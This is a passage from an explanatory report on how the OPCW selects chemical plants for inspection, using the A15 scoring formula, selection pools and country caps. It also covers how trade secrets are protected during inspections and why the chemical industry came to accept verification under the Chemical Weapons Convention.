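| P | Whether any plant makes PSF chemicals | 7 if at least one does; otherwise 1 |
| A | Time since the last inspection | 1 if there was none in the previous 10 years; otherwise the number of years since the last one, divided by 10 |

The score rises faster than the number of plants because that number is raised to the power of 1.5. Four plants contribute a factor of 8, and nine contribute a factor of 27.

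The production factor is highest for plants with mid-range output. The OPCW's 2011 paper does not explain this, but Switzerland's paper suggests a reason in its discussion of Schedule 3. Plants with very large outputs usually run one process continuously, and their owners cannot easily switch them to small amounts of something else. A site that makes very little may have less capacity to misuse.

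The Secretariat set the values of G by comparing the product groups with what inspectors had found at sites they had already visited. This was the only difference between A14 and A15. The product group codes come from an international classification of traded goods. Pesticides and medicines are among the highest-scoring groups, and soap and fertiliser are among the lowest.

Two hypothetical sites have never had an inspection. The first has four plants, one of which makes a PSF chemical. The site produces 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes a year, and its main product is in the top group. The second has one plant, which makes more than 10,000 tonnes a year of an ordinary organic chemical in the lowest group.

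| | N^1.5 | M | G | P | A | A15 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four plants, one of them PSF | 8 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1,176 |
| Single bulk producer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If inspectors visited the first site and nothing else changed, its score three years later would be 1,176 × 0.3, or about 353.

The OPCW treats a score of 100 or more as high relevance, a score below 10 as low and anything in between as medium. A site with one plant can reach high relevance only if it has the maximum values for M, G and P, which give a score of 147 if inspectors have not visited in the previous 10 years. A site without a PSF plant needs at least three plants to reach high relevance.

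Everything in the formula except the date of the last inspection comes from the government's declaration. The risk assessment for Schedule 2 sites includes equipment that inspectors have seen. An OCPF declaration doesn't show whether the reactors are glass-lined or whether the plant can switch products, so neither fact affects the score. Errors in a declaration can also change the score a lot. If the government left the PSF plant out of the declaration for the first site, the score would fall from 1,176 to about 109, with the other figures unchanged.

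Errors can waste inspections too. In 2024, three teams visited OCPFs that turned out not to be inspectable because of mistakes in their declarations.

### Four pools

A site's score affects its chances of inspection, first by determining which pool the site goes into and then by adjusting its odds within that pool.

The Secretariat ranks each country's uninspected OCPFs by score. The top third go into pool A, the middle third into pool B and the bottom third into pool C. The Secretariat then combines all countries' A pools into one, and does the same with B and C. Pool D contains the sites already inspected.

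Sites are ranked within each country, so a site with a modest score can land in pool A if the other sites in its country score lower. Overall, the pools still differ widely. In the draw for 2022, the median score was 55 in pool A, 9 in pool B and 1 in pool C, according to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023).

The Secretariat first sets aside repeat inspections for pool D. It divides the rest in fixed proportions, taking 85 per cent from pool A, 10 per cent from pool B and 5 per cent from pool C. For 2015, Gulay and Forman report a budget of 169 OCPF inspections, of which 34 were repeat visits. The remaining 135 would include about 115 from pool A, 13 from pool B and 7 from pool C.

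Low-scoring sites stay in the draw to deter cheating. If the Secretariat drew only from pool A, a government could work out which of its sites would never receive a first inspection and put an illicit process in one of them. Because 5 per cent of first inspections go to pool C, hiding a process at such a site carries a small risk of discovery.

Some plant sites belong to more than one category, for example because they make both a Schedule 3 chemical and unlisted organic chemicals. Under a 2014 rule, if the OPCW has inspected such a site in one category, the draw treats it as already inspected in the other. This reduces the chance that inspectors will visit the same company twice under different categories.

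### How the draw weights countries

Within each pool, the Secretariat gives every country two sets of points:

geographical points = 1 + half the square root of the number of its sites in the pool

technical points = 1 + half the square root of the sum of their A15 scores

To calculate a country's geographical share, the OPCW divides the country's geographical points by the total for all countries in the pool. It calculates the technical share in the same way from the technical points. The average of the two shares is the chance that any one draw selects a site in that country. The OPCW divides the geographical share equally among the country's sites and the technical share in proportion to their scores.

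The square root gives countries with many sites more inspections than countries with few, but far fewer per site. A country with 400 sites in a pool gets 1 + 20/2 = 11 geographical points, while a country with four sites gets 1 + 2/2 = 2. The first country has 100 times as many sites but only 5.5 times as many points, so each of its sites has about one-eighteenth the geographical weight of a site in the second.

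The technical points also favour small countries, because the Secretariat takes the square root of a country's total score, not of each site's score. The following invented example assumes a pool of only two countries.

| | Large country | Small country |
|---|---|---|
| Sites in the pool | 400 | 4 |
| Average A15 score | 49 | 1 |
| Sum of scores | 19,600 | 4 |
| Geographical points | 11 | 2 |
| Technical points | 71 | 2 |
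| Chance per draw of a site with the average score | 0.23% | 2.3% |

The site in the small country is ten times as likely to be drawn as a site in the large country, even though its score is one forty-ninth as high. If one of the 400 sites in the large country were the four-plant site that scored 1,176, its chance would be about 3.0 per cent per draw, only a third higher than that of a site in the small country with a score of 1. Real pools contain more countries, which changes the numbers, but the Secretariat applies the same square roots.

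The draw takes place in the autumn before the inspection year. Staff check the declarations and run several simulations to see how the inspections would be distributed, correcting the data where necessary. They then freeze the data, and the Director-General runs the program that makes the official selection. The Secretariat's inspection planners receive the list.

### The yearly cap for each country

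The Verification Annex also limits how many inspections a country can receive each year at its Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs combined. The limit is three plus 5 per cent of the number of sites it declares in those two categories, or 20, whichever is lower. The formula reaches 20 at 340 sites (3 + 0.05 × 340 = 20), so declaring more sites beyond that does not raise the limit.

| Declared Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs | Maximum inspections a year | Largest share of sites that inspectors could visit in a year |
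|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 40 | 5 | 12.5% |
| 100 | 8 | 8% |
| 340 | 20 | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Facility agreements* (2015) gives 20 as the limit for the United States. No site in either category may be inspected more than twice a year.

The cap has the greatest effect in the country with the most plants. The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2020) shows that the most sites any one country had in the 2019 draw was 299 in pool A, 338 in pool B and 301 in pool C. Since the Secretariat divides each country's sites into thirds, the three figures almost certainly belong to the same country, which would then have had 938 OCPFs that inspectors had never visited. Even if all 20 of its yearly inspections went to these sites, visiting each one once would take 47 years.

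When the draw selects more sites in a country than the cap allows, the Secretariat gives the extra inspections to other countries in the order of the draw. This moves inspections away from the countries with the most plants. In the plan for 2022, countries in the OPCW's Asian group had 59 per cent of inspectable OCPFs but received 51 per cent of the inspections.

The cap has also reduced the number of Schedule 3 inspections. The Secretariat selects these sites by a weighted random method, approved by the Executive Council in 1999, that uses geography and the information available about each site. The OPCW's *Updated Assessment of a Methodology for the Selection* (2013) found that one country, which it did not name, had nearly half of the inspectable Schedule 3 sites. Of the 154 sites that inspectors had never visited, fewer than 20 were in other countries.

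The Secretariat had planned 29 Schedule 3 inspections for 2013, nine of them repeat visits. It expected that the other 20 would soon all have to take place in that one country, using up its whole allowance and leaving no inspections for its many OCPFs.

Making more repeat visits elsewhere would not have solved the problem either, because a country with only one Schedule 3 site might then have had that site inspected more than once in three years. The OPCW therefore suggested reducing the total to 19, and the 2015 budget provided for that number. In 2024, inspectors visited only ten Schedule 3 sites.

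Switzerland's assessment gives some reason to accept low inspection coverage of Schedule 3 plants. Switzerland described most of them as large, continuous and dedicated to one product, which makes them hard to convert quickly. It also thought governments were rather unlikely to still use Schedule 3 chemicals as weapons. Neither point applies to multipurpose OCPFs, which share the same national inspection allowance.

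### Targeting against geographical balance

States Parties have asked the Secretariat to concentrate on the most relevant plants and also to spread its inspections across many countries. In 2011, the Executive Council set guidelines for distributing inspections among countries. At least half of the countries with inspectable sites, and if possible 60 per cent, should receive an inspection each year. No country should go more than about eight years between inspections. The Secretariat should also give priority to sites that inspectors have never visited.

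The two aims compete for the same inspections. Most countries have few plants, so reaching half of those countries means visiting some low-scoring sites while hundreds of higher-scoring ones elsewhere go unvisited. But a government with four chemical plants may be as willing to make a weapon as one with 400. If the OPCW sent nearly all its inspectors to the countries with the largest industries, other governments could make one with little risk of discovery.

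The Secretariat reports on the results every year. The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2022) covers the 2021 draw, and the 2020 and 2023 reports cover the 2019 and 2022 draws.

| Inspection year | High-scoring sites as a share of all inspectable OCPFs | High-scoring sites as a share of OCPF inspections | Share of eligible countries receiving any industry inspection |
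|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 16% | 31% | 52% |
| 2021 (planned) | 22% | 37% | 56% |
| 2022 (planned) | 22% | 40% | 53% |

The figures for 2021 and 2022 are for planned inspections because the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted the actual ones. In 2021, inspectors visited only 38 of the 162 OCPFs planned. The 2022 budget covered 110, but the Secretariat based its review on a full list of 162 so that it could judge the method on a more normal year.

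In all three years, high-scoring sites received close to twice their proportional share of inspections. The draw therefore favours relevant plants, but less than the OPCW forecast in 2011, when it expected 54 per cent of inspections to go to sites with scores of 100 or more.

Nearly all of the targeting comes from taking 85 per cent of first inspections from pool A. Once a site is in a pool, its score has little influence on whether it is chosen. The 2022 review compared all the sites in pool A with those the Secretariat chose from it.

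| A15 score | Share of sites in pool A, 2022 | Share of planned inspections from pool A, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 14% | 25% |
| 10 to 100 | 49% | 33% |
| 100 or more | 37% | 42% |

High-scoring sites were inspected slightly more often than they would have been in a plain lottery, low-scoring sites much more often, and medium-scoring sites less often. In 2019, high-scoring sites had no advantage, with 35 per cent of the pool and 34.5 per cent of the inspections. The country weighting probably accounts for much of this. A small country's best site may score only 5, but it still goes into pool A and then benefits from the square root. The cap has a similar effect when it moves inspections out of the largest countries.

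In 2020, the Secretariat wrote that the method only "partially" achieved its goals and recommended adjusting the odds to better target the most relevant sites within each pool. Its reviews in 2022 and 2023 concluded that the method did achieve its goals, although both repeated the finding that scores had little effect within a pool. A change in 2019 had improved geographical spread, raising the number of countries due to receive an OCPF inspection from 37 in 2019 to 46 in the plan for 2020, but the Secretariat had warned that this improvement was unlikely to last.

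Most countries are running out of sites that inspectors have not visited. By the 2022 draw, three-quarters of the countries with inspectable OCPFs had few or no unvisited ones left. Another 15 countries were likely to reach that point within a few years, leaving four or five with large numbers. If only five countries had unvisited sites, the annual cap on inspections in each country would limit first inspections to 100 a year in total, and any Schedule 3 inspections in those countries would count toward that 100. To match the 137 OCPF inspections it carried out in 2024, the OPCW would then have to make at least 37 repeat visits in other countries.

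Repeat visits have become more common. From 2005 to 2011, the Director-General reserved 5 per cent of OCPF inspections for them, and by 2015 the figure was 20 per cent. Some governments complained that inspectors were returning to the same sites too soon. The 2019 changes lengthened the average gap between visits but did not rule out a quick return. Repeat visits make it riskier for a company to start illicit activity after inspectors leave, but they also take up inspections that could go to plants the OPCW has never seen.

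### How many inspections governments will pay for

States Parties set the total number of industry inspections when they approve the OPCW's budget. Before the pandemic it was 241 a year, and it has not yet returned to that level. In October 2025, India objected that the latest draft budget provided for only 210 inspections in 2026, and argued that the OPCW could carry out 241 without more money. States Parties adopted the budget for 2026 and 2027 at a conference the following month (OPCW, 2025). In its statement there, India still gave the figures as 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, and urged the Secretariat to carry out all 241 in 2027 (*Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027*, 2025).

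Returning to 241 inspections would make only a modest difference to most plants. If the OPCW divided them as it did in 2015, 169 would go to OCPFs, which would shorten the average interval between visits from 32 years to 26, based on the number of sites open to inspection at the end of 2024. The figure for 2027 may also change. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents* lists an Executive Council decision of 7 October 2026 on a draft programme and budget for 2027.

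## How does the OPCW protect trade secrets?

The OPCW protects trade secrets mainly by collecting as few of them as it can. Inspectors may ask only for what they need to check compliance, and they normally read the most sensitive documents at the plant and leave them there. The Secretariat classifies what they bring back to The Hague and limits who can read it. National laws add further protection, and in the United States a company can sue the US government over a leak.

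Inspectors know chemistry, so if they see a reactor's temperature and the label on a drum of catalyst, they may learn something a competitor would pay for. But the same details can also help them judge whether the plant is making what the company claims.

### The Confidentiality Annex

The Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex) sets out the basic rules. It makes the Director-General of the OPCW responsible for protecting confidential information. Inspectors must use the least intrusive methods that still let them do their job, and they may not record information they come across by chance if it has no bearing on compliance.

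The OPCW's confidentiality policy (2017) sorts information into three levels by how much damage a leak could do to a country, a company, a person or the Convention.

| Level | Damage from a leak | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm | General reports on inspection results; routine confidential letters |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports; facility agreements; unpublished information about production processes |
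| Highly protected | Serious damage | Samples and test results; process flow diagrams; process settings such as temperatures; lists of customers and the amounts sold to each |

The government that submits a declaration chooses which of the three levels it has. The United States marks all the facility information in its declarations as protected under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 718*, the American regulation on confidential business information. Only the government that supplied the information can agree to lower its level, and the classification lasts indefinitely unless that government sets an end date.

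Governments can use this power very broadly. In its report on 2024, the OPCW names seven of the eight countries that declared chemical weapons and calls the eighth "a State Party", because that government has asked the OPCW to treat its name as highly protected. Outside researchers have long identified it as South Korea despite the classification.

### Following one recipe through an inspection

Suppose the British thiodiglycol maker from the earlier example has developed a catalyst that lets it use less raw material than its competitors. Its trade secrets are the catalyst's composition and the reactor's operating temperature.

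The company's declaration does not ask for either, so the recipe is at risk only when inspectors arrive at the plant.

The company's first task is to tell its escorts what is secret. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns American companies that the government will not treat information as confidential unless the company has identified it. The Bureau suggests several ways to protect it:

- black out unrelated details in records;
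- remove sensitive papers from areas that inspectors may enter;
- cover equipment;
- log off computers;
- plan a route that avoids sensitive areas;
- limit how many inspectors enter a particular room.

It also suggests leaving a sensitive item where it is and not drawing attention to it, because an experienced inspector who saw a sheet over a single gauge would know which gauge matters.

The thiodiglycol maker could cover the reactor's temperature display and the labels on the catalyst drums. It could black out the process settings on its batch sheets but leave the dates, batch numbers and quantities, so inspectors could still trace the 12 tonnes in the declaration.

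The yield is harder to hide, because inspectors need it to check for undeclared production. It would also show a competitor how good the catalyst is. The company could give a range instead of an exact figure, but a wider range would make it easier to hide production.

In the earlier invented example, a ratio of 0.78 to 0.84 tonnes of raw material per tonne of product meant that up to 31 tonnes of product could have gone undeclared. If the company had told inspectors only that the ratio was between 0.75 and 0.90, the same 336 tonnes of raw material could have made up to 448 tonnes of product, 48 more than the plant recorded.

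Reading the records on site avoids much of this problem. Inspectors can see the actual yields, do the calculation and leave the papers behind. Under the OPCW's policy, the plant may usually keep process settings and flow diagrams, which inspectors see only during the visit. The Secretariat doesn't formally classify these documents because it never receives them, but inspectors must treat what they read as highly protected.

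Inspectors can also carry information away without meaning to. The policy counts dust, filters and clothing as possible sources, since a laboratory might identify a catalyst from traces on overalls. Escorts can arrange for inspectors to change clothes, leave personal belongings outside or clean their instruments. If nothing else works, the equipment may have to stay at the plant. The government is not allowed to use these precautions to delay the inspection.

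An inspector might still glimpse the temperature display before someone covers it. If the temperature has no bearing on compliance, the inspector is not allowed to write it down or pass it on, even to the rest of the team. But the inspector will remember it, so this protection depends on the inspector's honesty.

The inspection report may contain only facts relevant to compliance. For the thiodiglycol maker, inspectors would confirm the quantities and state whether they found any sign of Schedule 1 chemicals. They would have no reason to describe the catalyst.

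The government can argue that a fact is irrelevant, but if the inspectors still consider it relevant after full consultations, the government may not object to their including it in the preliminary findings. If the reactor was running at a temperature that made no sense for thiodiglycol, for example, the team could report the temperature.

### Who can read the file in The Hague

The inspection report goes to the Secretariat, usually as a protected document. Staff can read it only if they need it for their work, whatever their seniority. The Secretariat records who has had access and when. As far as it can, it stores information about plants under codes so that someone who picks up a file can't immediately tell which site it concerns.

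The rules are stricter for highly protected material. Each person needs case-by-case written authorisation to access it. Copying a document normally requires permission from a senior colleague, and the Secretariat numbers the copies.

The Secretariat must notify a country's government at least 30 days before giving an employee access to confidential information about that country. It does not notify the company directly. In the United States, however, the Bureau of Industry and Security sends the company a copy of the final inspection report.

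Other governments can also see some of the information. The Confidentiality Annex requires the Secretariat to give States Parties the data they need to be confident that others are complying, regardless of how those data are classified. These data include declarations, such as the list of Schedule 2 sites, to the extent that the Verification Annex allows. A government that receives them must protect them at least as well as it protects its own comparable secrets.

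So a company's information may end up in ministries all over the world, including in countries where its competitors are based. The OPCW can ask those governments how they handle the information, but it does not control how they store it. The declaration includes the fact that the company makes thiodiglycol but not the recipe, so only the recipe avoids this risk.

Secretariat staff must keep confidential information secret even after they leave. Each employee also signs a secrecy agreement that lasts through their employment and for five years afterwards. A good catalyst may stay valuable for longer than that, and the company would then have to rely on the general duty of secrecy.

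### Rejecting an inspector

A government can also keep a particular inspector out of the country. Under Part II of the Verification Annex, the Secretariat sends governments the names, nationalities and qualifications of the people it proposes to appoint as inspectors. A government has 30 days to refuse anyone on the list and does not have to give a reason. It can also object to an inspector it has already accepted, and the objection takes effect 30 days later.

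A host government may reject a designated inspector only before the Secretariat announces an inspection. Otherwise, it could wait to see which plant the OPCW had chosen and then reject the inspector who knew most about that kind of plant.

The right to refuse an inspector belongs to the government, so a company that distrusts one, perhaps because that person once worked for a competitor, has to persuade its National Authority to object. Too many refusals could leave the OPCW without enough suitable inspectors for a country. If the Director-General thinks this is happening, he can take the matter to the Executive Council.

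### Managed access and its limit

Under the Confidentiality Annex, governments using managed access may take any measures they consider necessary to protect secrets, "provided that they fulfil their obligations to demonstrate compliance". The OPCW's policy also forbids governments from using confidentiality to conceal a violation.

The rules for challenge inspections are the most explicit about what a government must do if it gives inspectors less than full access. It must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion in some other way.

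Suppose a company does not want inspectors to see a new reactor behind a locked door. It could let one inspector look inside briefly, or cover the control panel and let the whole team examine the pipework. It could also provide a sample from the reactor for the inspectors to test with their restricted software.

If none of these steps settles the question, the inspectors can record an uncertainty, and at a Schedule 2 site they may come back sooner. A company can therefore protect a secret without penalty as long as it has another convincing way to show what the plant is doing.

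Another technique is random selective access, in which inspectors choose a random sample of rooms, containers or records and see only those. It can work well even when the company keeps most of its records hidden. Suppose a plant has 200 batch records and has falsified ten of them.

| Records that inspectors choose at random | Chance that they include at least one false record |
|---|---|
| 10 | 41% |
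| 20 | 66% |
| 40 | 90% |

Inspectors who see a fifth of the records would have a nine-in-ten chance of picking a false one. They would still have to recognise it as false. The company must also not know beforehand which records they will choose, and it must show them the complete list. If it kept separate books for the extra production, inspectors would find nothing, however many of the official records they sampled.

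A challenge inspection creates a further risk for companies because the accusing government may ask to send an observer, who may see confidential information if the host government admits them. The accusing government must ensure that its observer keeps this information secret and must have legal penalties in place for breaches.

### What happens after a leak

The Director-General must investigate if a State Party alleges a breach or if there is enough other evidence of one. Companies can't trigger an investigation simply by alleging a breach, so their surest way to get one is to have their government make the allegation. The investigators may interview staff, examine records and consult industry representatives. If they have not finished after three months, the Director-General should send those involved a progress report.

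The OPCW's Director-General can discipline current employees who breach confidentiality. For former employees, the penalties include a written censure, a ban on working for the OPCW again and the loss of financial entitlements. Inspectors have legal immunity for their work, but the Director-General can waive it after a serious breach so that a national court can try the case.

Disputes between a government and the OPCW go to the Confidentiality Commission. It has 20 members, four from each of the OPCW's five regional groups, with experience in fields such as law, data security and the chemical industry. The Commission first tries to mediate. If mediation fails, it writes a report with recommendations, which the parties do not have to follow. It can issue a binding decision only if the dispute is between two governments and both agree to one.

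Under the Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff, so a company that lost a valuable recipe through an inspector's misconduct would have to rely on national law for compensation.

### What American law adds

The 1998 U.S. implementing law protects companies at several stages. The U.S. Code's *Ex. Ord. No. 13128* (1999) makes the Secretary of Commerce responsible for obtaining a warrant when a company refuses an inspection.

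The law defines confidential business information broadly. It includes financial and research data, any chemical structure, any plant design or operating method, and any sale or shipment of a chemical. It even includes any result that identifies the type or quantity of chemicals a plant used or produced.

This definition mainly determines how officials have to handle the information. If companies could withhold everything it covers, inspectors could hardly check a Schedule 2 declaration. During an inspection, the company identifies what is confidential, and the government's escorts decide whether inspectors need it. The company may cover or remove only what the escorts consider unrelated to the inspection or unnecessary for it. Inspectors receive any other confidential information, marked as protected or highly protected.

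The public generally can't obtain this information through freedom of information requests. The government can release it if it decides that disclosure is in the national interest, but it normally has to tell the company first. Congressional committees responsible for the subject can also demand it.

Under the U.S. Code, a company can sue the American government for property it lost through an OPCW inspector's actions. The company must give a year's notice, and the government must use that time to seek redress through diplomacy and other means. In court, the company must first present enough evidence that someone disclosed or took its information without authorisation because of an inspector's actions. The government then has to disprove the claim, and it can't rely on its usual immunity from lawsuits.

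American taxpayers therefore cover a loss for which the OPCW accepts no liability. By law, the government must try to recover the money. Foreign people and companies responsible for a leak face sanctions for at least ten years, and foreign governments that knowingly helped face them for at least five. The President can waive the sanctions on governments for national security reasons. Inspectors who deliberately leak secrets can also lose the right to enter the United States if the leak costs an American company money and makes the US government liable.

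Wilful disclosure carries a penalty of up to five years in prison. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 22, §6744*, a summary of the statute, this applies to Secretariat employees as well as American officials. An American prosecutor would probably need the Director-General to waive an inspector's immunity first.

Two other American rules have drawn more criticism. Samples that inspectors take in the United States may not leave the country for analysis, and the President may refuse an inspection that could threaten national security. Critics argued that other countries would copy these exceptions. A government with something to hide could then refuse an inspection and cite the American example. The Convention itself does not allow a government to refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds.

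Supporters of the ban on exporting samples feared that a foreign laboratory could extract trade secrets from them. To guard against this, OPCW policy requires outside laboratories to sign secrecy agreements. The government concerned must also be told when the laboratories have destroyed or returned its samples.

The ban probably makes little difference in routine inspections, because inspectors send samples off-site only as a last resort and could then use an approved laboratory in the United States. It could matter much more in a challenge inspection, because the accusing government might not trust a laboratory in the country it had accused.

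The President's power to refuse an inspection is harder to defend as a protection for trade secrets. Managed access already lets the government cover sensitive equipment and keep inspectors away from unrelated information. A refusal would leave inspectors with nothing to assess. By the end of 2024, no government had requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows whether a President would refuse one.

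### Leaks, break-ins and hacking attempts

No company is publicly known to have lost a trade secret through a routine OPCW inspection. The OPCW has had other security failures, however, and foreign intelligence officers have tried to get into its systems.

In April 2018, Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian military intelligence officers who had parked a rented car next to the OPCW's headquarters, with equipment in the boot for breaking into wireless networks. The OPCW was then examining the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England and an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria. The Netherlands expelled the officers, and it made the case public that October. Russia denied the accusation.

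The OPCW also had a serious leak from inside in 2019, when an internal assessment of the Douma attack became public. An investigation published in February 2020 found that two former inspectors had breached their duty of confidentiality. The document concerned a possible war crime, not a company's secrets, but the inspectors had worked under the same general secrecy rules as those who visit chemical plants.

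On 3 December 2021, protesters got into the OPCW's headquarters. The OPCW has since rebuilt the entrance lobby with new turnstiles, doors and floor-to-ceiling glass. At the end of 2024, the headquarters still needed about €6 million of work, including a new perimeter fence, to meet the United Nations' minimum security standards.

Attempts to hack the OPCW have continued. It reported a high volume of phishing and malware attacks in 2024, many of them sophisticated and aimed specifically at its staff. That year, it introduced a tool to control and monitor the accounts with the widest access to its computer systems.

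Governments make mistakes with confidential information too. The OPCW counted 25 errors by States Parties in 2023 and 10 in 2024, and linked the fall to training for National Authorities. The totals do not show how serious the errors were or whether anyone outside the governments saw the information. The same chapter of the 2024 report mentions the Confidentiality Commission's annual meeting but does not mention any dispute brought to the commission.

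The OPCW's internal oversight office audits the confidentiality system separately from the staff who run it. The Director-General must also report to States Parties every year on breaches, alleged breaches and lost material. But the full report of an investigation goes only to those directly involved. Other governments can ask for a version without the confidential details, so a company in one of those countries might never learn exactly how a leak happened.

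The lack of known commercial leaks is only weak evidence that none has occurred. A company whose recipe leaks still has the recipe, so it may not notice the leak. If a competitor later starts using a similar catalyst, it may have developed the catalyst itself, hired a former employee or hacked the company. Even a company that suspected an inspector might keep quiet to avoid alarming its customers.

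American declaration forms are better evidence of how much a thief could gain from the OPCW's files. The Bureau of Industry and Security classes no field on its OCPF form as confidential business information, although companies can ask for protection of particular details. Someone who stole all the OCPF declarations would mostly get names, addresses, product groups and tonnage bands. Schedule 2 declarations would be worth more, since the Bureau treats every field as confidential on five of its eight forms for those sites.

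## Why did the chemical industry accept inspections?

The large chemical companies supported a ban on chemical weapons long before anyone had settled how inspections would work. They no longer made such weapons, they did not want the public to associate them with poison gas, and they expected better rules if they helped write them. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, which had about a third of the world's chemical production capacity when the negotiations ended in 1992.

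### From opponents to supporters

American companies had not always favoured a ban. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use of chemical weapons in war. Part of the US chemical industry had made those weapons during the First World War, and it successfully lobbied the Senate against ratification, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993). The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975.

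Public anger over the use of napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange in the Vietnam War convinced chemical companies that military work could seriously harm their reputation. In 1978, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90 per cent of US production capacity, began to support negotiations on a worldwide ban on chemical weapons.

The Office of Technology Assessment attributes the decision partly to the industry having no military business to lose. The association also thought it would do better by shaping the treaty than by waiting for governments to present a finished one. It saw that supporting a ban would be good publicity and opposing one very bad.

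Governments gave the companies good reason to expect inspections. In 1984, Vice President George Bush told the negotiators in Geneva that no sensible government would enter a treaty without a way to verify it. Satellites cannot distinguish a pesticide plant from a nerve-agent plant, so verification would require inspectors inside factories. The association made support for a treaty its formal policy in October 1987 and set up a working group of executives from ten large companies, which met regularly with US officials.

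### The Canberra conference

In September 1989, the Australian government brought diplomats and chemical companies together in Canberra for the Government-Industry Conference Against Chemical Weapons. About 400 delegates came, and the companies represented some 95 per cent of world production capacity. An Australian prime minister said in a statement in PM Transcripts that 65 governments took part and that this was the first time the world's chemical industry had collectively supported a convention.

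By then, chemical companies were implicated in the spread of chemical weapons, much of which depended in the 1980s on materials bought from private firms. Iraq had used such weapons on a large scale in its war with Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* noted that supporters of the Canberra pledge included European industries linked to Libya's attempts to develop chemical weapons. Iran and Iraq were also parties to the pledge.

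The major producers had previously disagreed about inspections, and the secrecy of industrial processes was a central issue in Geneva. American, European, Japanese and Australian companies spent months negotiating the pledge in private. The Los Angeles Times reported that the last obstacle was developing countries' worry that a ban would hold back their economies.

The conference also gave the companies a lasting way to communicate with the negotiators. Trade associations from the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and Western Europe formed a forum that met regularly in Geneva. The Office of Technology Assessment credits the forum with several provisions that limit how intrusive inspections can be, and says the forum's experts helped shape the procedures for commercial plants. Will Carpenter, who chaired the American working group, said the industry had managed "to bring the diplomats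 to reality" about what a technically sound treaty needed.

### Trial inspections

Governments tried out the inspection procedures first, so neither side had to guess how they would work. Countries negotiating the treaty carried out more than 200 trial inspections at their own facilities and at company plants. CBW Events, an online archive on chemical and biological weapons, lists an Australian paper on a trial in the chemical industry from as early as June 1986. In January 1991, Canada and the Netherlands gave the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the treaty, a report on their joint trial of a challenge inspection.

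The United States held seven trials, two of them simulations. The first three took place at commercial plants.

| Date | Plant | Main product | What the trial tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1989 | Akzo Chemicals, West Virginia | Dimethyl methylphosphonate, a Schedule 2 chemical that can be converted into nerve agent | Routine inspection |
| March 1990 | Alcolac, Maryland | Thiodiglycol | Routine inspection |
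| September 1990 | Monsanto, Louisiana | A herbicide containing phosphorus | Challenge inspection with managed access |

The Alcolac trial went through all the steps that a Schedule 2 site now faces. The company prepared a declaration, inspectors made an initial visit, the two sides drafted a facility agreement, and a routine inspection followed. The trial also raised the problem of undeclared vessels connected to declared reactors. A company could use one to draw off material, so the Office of Technology Assessment, citing the report on the trial, suggested that a facility agreement might let inspectors sample such vessels at random.

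The trial inspections showed companies what inspectors would want to see, and showed negotiators which requests would stop production or reveal a company's recipes. They were a weaker test of whether inspectors could detect cheating, because the host companies were cooperating and had no violations to hide.

### What companies feared and what they obtained

Companies worried most about trade secrets. International inspection teams could include people from rival countries, who might be tempted to collect information unrelated to chemical weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the added risk might be small, because a determined competitor already had many other ways to spy.

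Paperwork was a bigger concern for small firms, which had fewer staff to do it and less experience with regulators. Companies that make small batches to order had a particular problem with the rule on declaring extra Schedule 2 production five days in advance. They often could not predict the coming year's orders, so they would have to amend their declarations repeatedly.

The final rules largely addressed these concerns. They gave companies advance notice and managed access, limited how long inspections could last, and reserved the most intrusive commercial inspections for Schedule 2 sites. Governments helped write these rules alongside the forum because they had their own secrets to protect.

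The industry also asked for inspections to cover more plants. In June 1991, the Chemical Manufacturers Association and its foreign counterparts proposed random inspections at every plant in the world that could make chemical weapons or their precursors. Until then, the plan had focused on plants that made known dual-use chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries.

Iraq's use of pesticide plants to make chemical weapons gave negotiators a security reason to extend inspections to more plants. Wider coverage would make it riskier for a government to hide weapons production in an ordinary plant. The industry had a commercial reason to support it, since wider coverage would spread the burden to competitors in other countries. With so many plants subject to selection, each would also have only a small chance of a visit.

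Negotiators widened the system, but by less than the industry had suggested. The US government first favoured the industry's proposal, but pressed for a narrower definition after realising that the proposal would expose sensitive military sites where treaty-controlled chemicals were made or stored. Some developing countries also wanted to protect their young chemical industries.

American companies had another reason to prefer routine inspections. A routine visit might quietly settle a foreign government's doubts about a plant, whereas a challenge inspection would amount to a public accusation.

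Industry support for the treaty was not unanimous. Before the Senate voted, its Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, on what the opening statement called the treaty's "destructive effects" on American business. The witnesses included executives from Spears Manufacturing and Dixie Chemical and the president of the United States Business and Industrial Council. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997 (FindLaw, *The Chemical Weapons Convention*), five days before it entered into force.

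### What inspections were expected to cost

The company that hosted the first American trial put its costs at $10,000, for about 100 hours of work and the use of its laboratory equipment. Industry representatives doubted that this figure was a good guide to the cost of real inspections, because those would involve foreign inspectors and probably different procedures.

The Department of Defense expected costs of $200,000 to $500,000 at the most difficult sites. These were large, complex plants, or plants doing secret work such as making materials for stealth aircraft, where staff would have to train escorts, cover equipment and rehearse. The Office of Technology Assessment suspected these figures were too high because some expenses, such as buying covers, would not recur, the department had probably overestimated the number of people needed, and companies would become more efficient with practice.

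American companies hosted their first inspection in May 2000, three years after the Convention entered into force. The General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes for Congress, then asked the first seven companies inspected what they had spent. Their answers ranged from $6,000 to $107,000, as Brock reported in *Experience of U.S. Industry With Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections* (2000).

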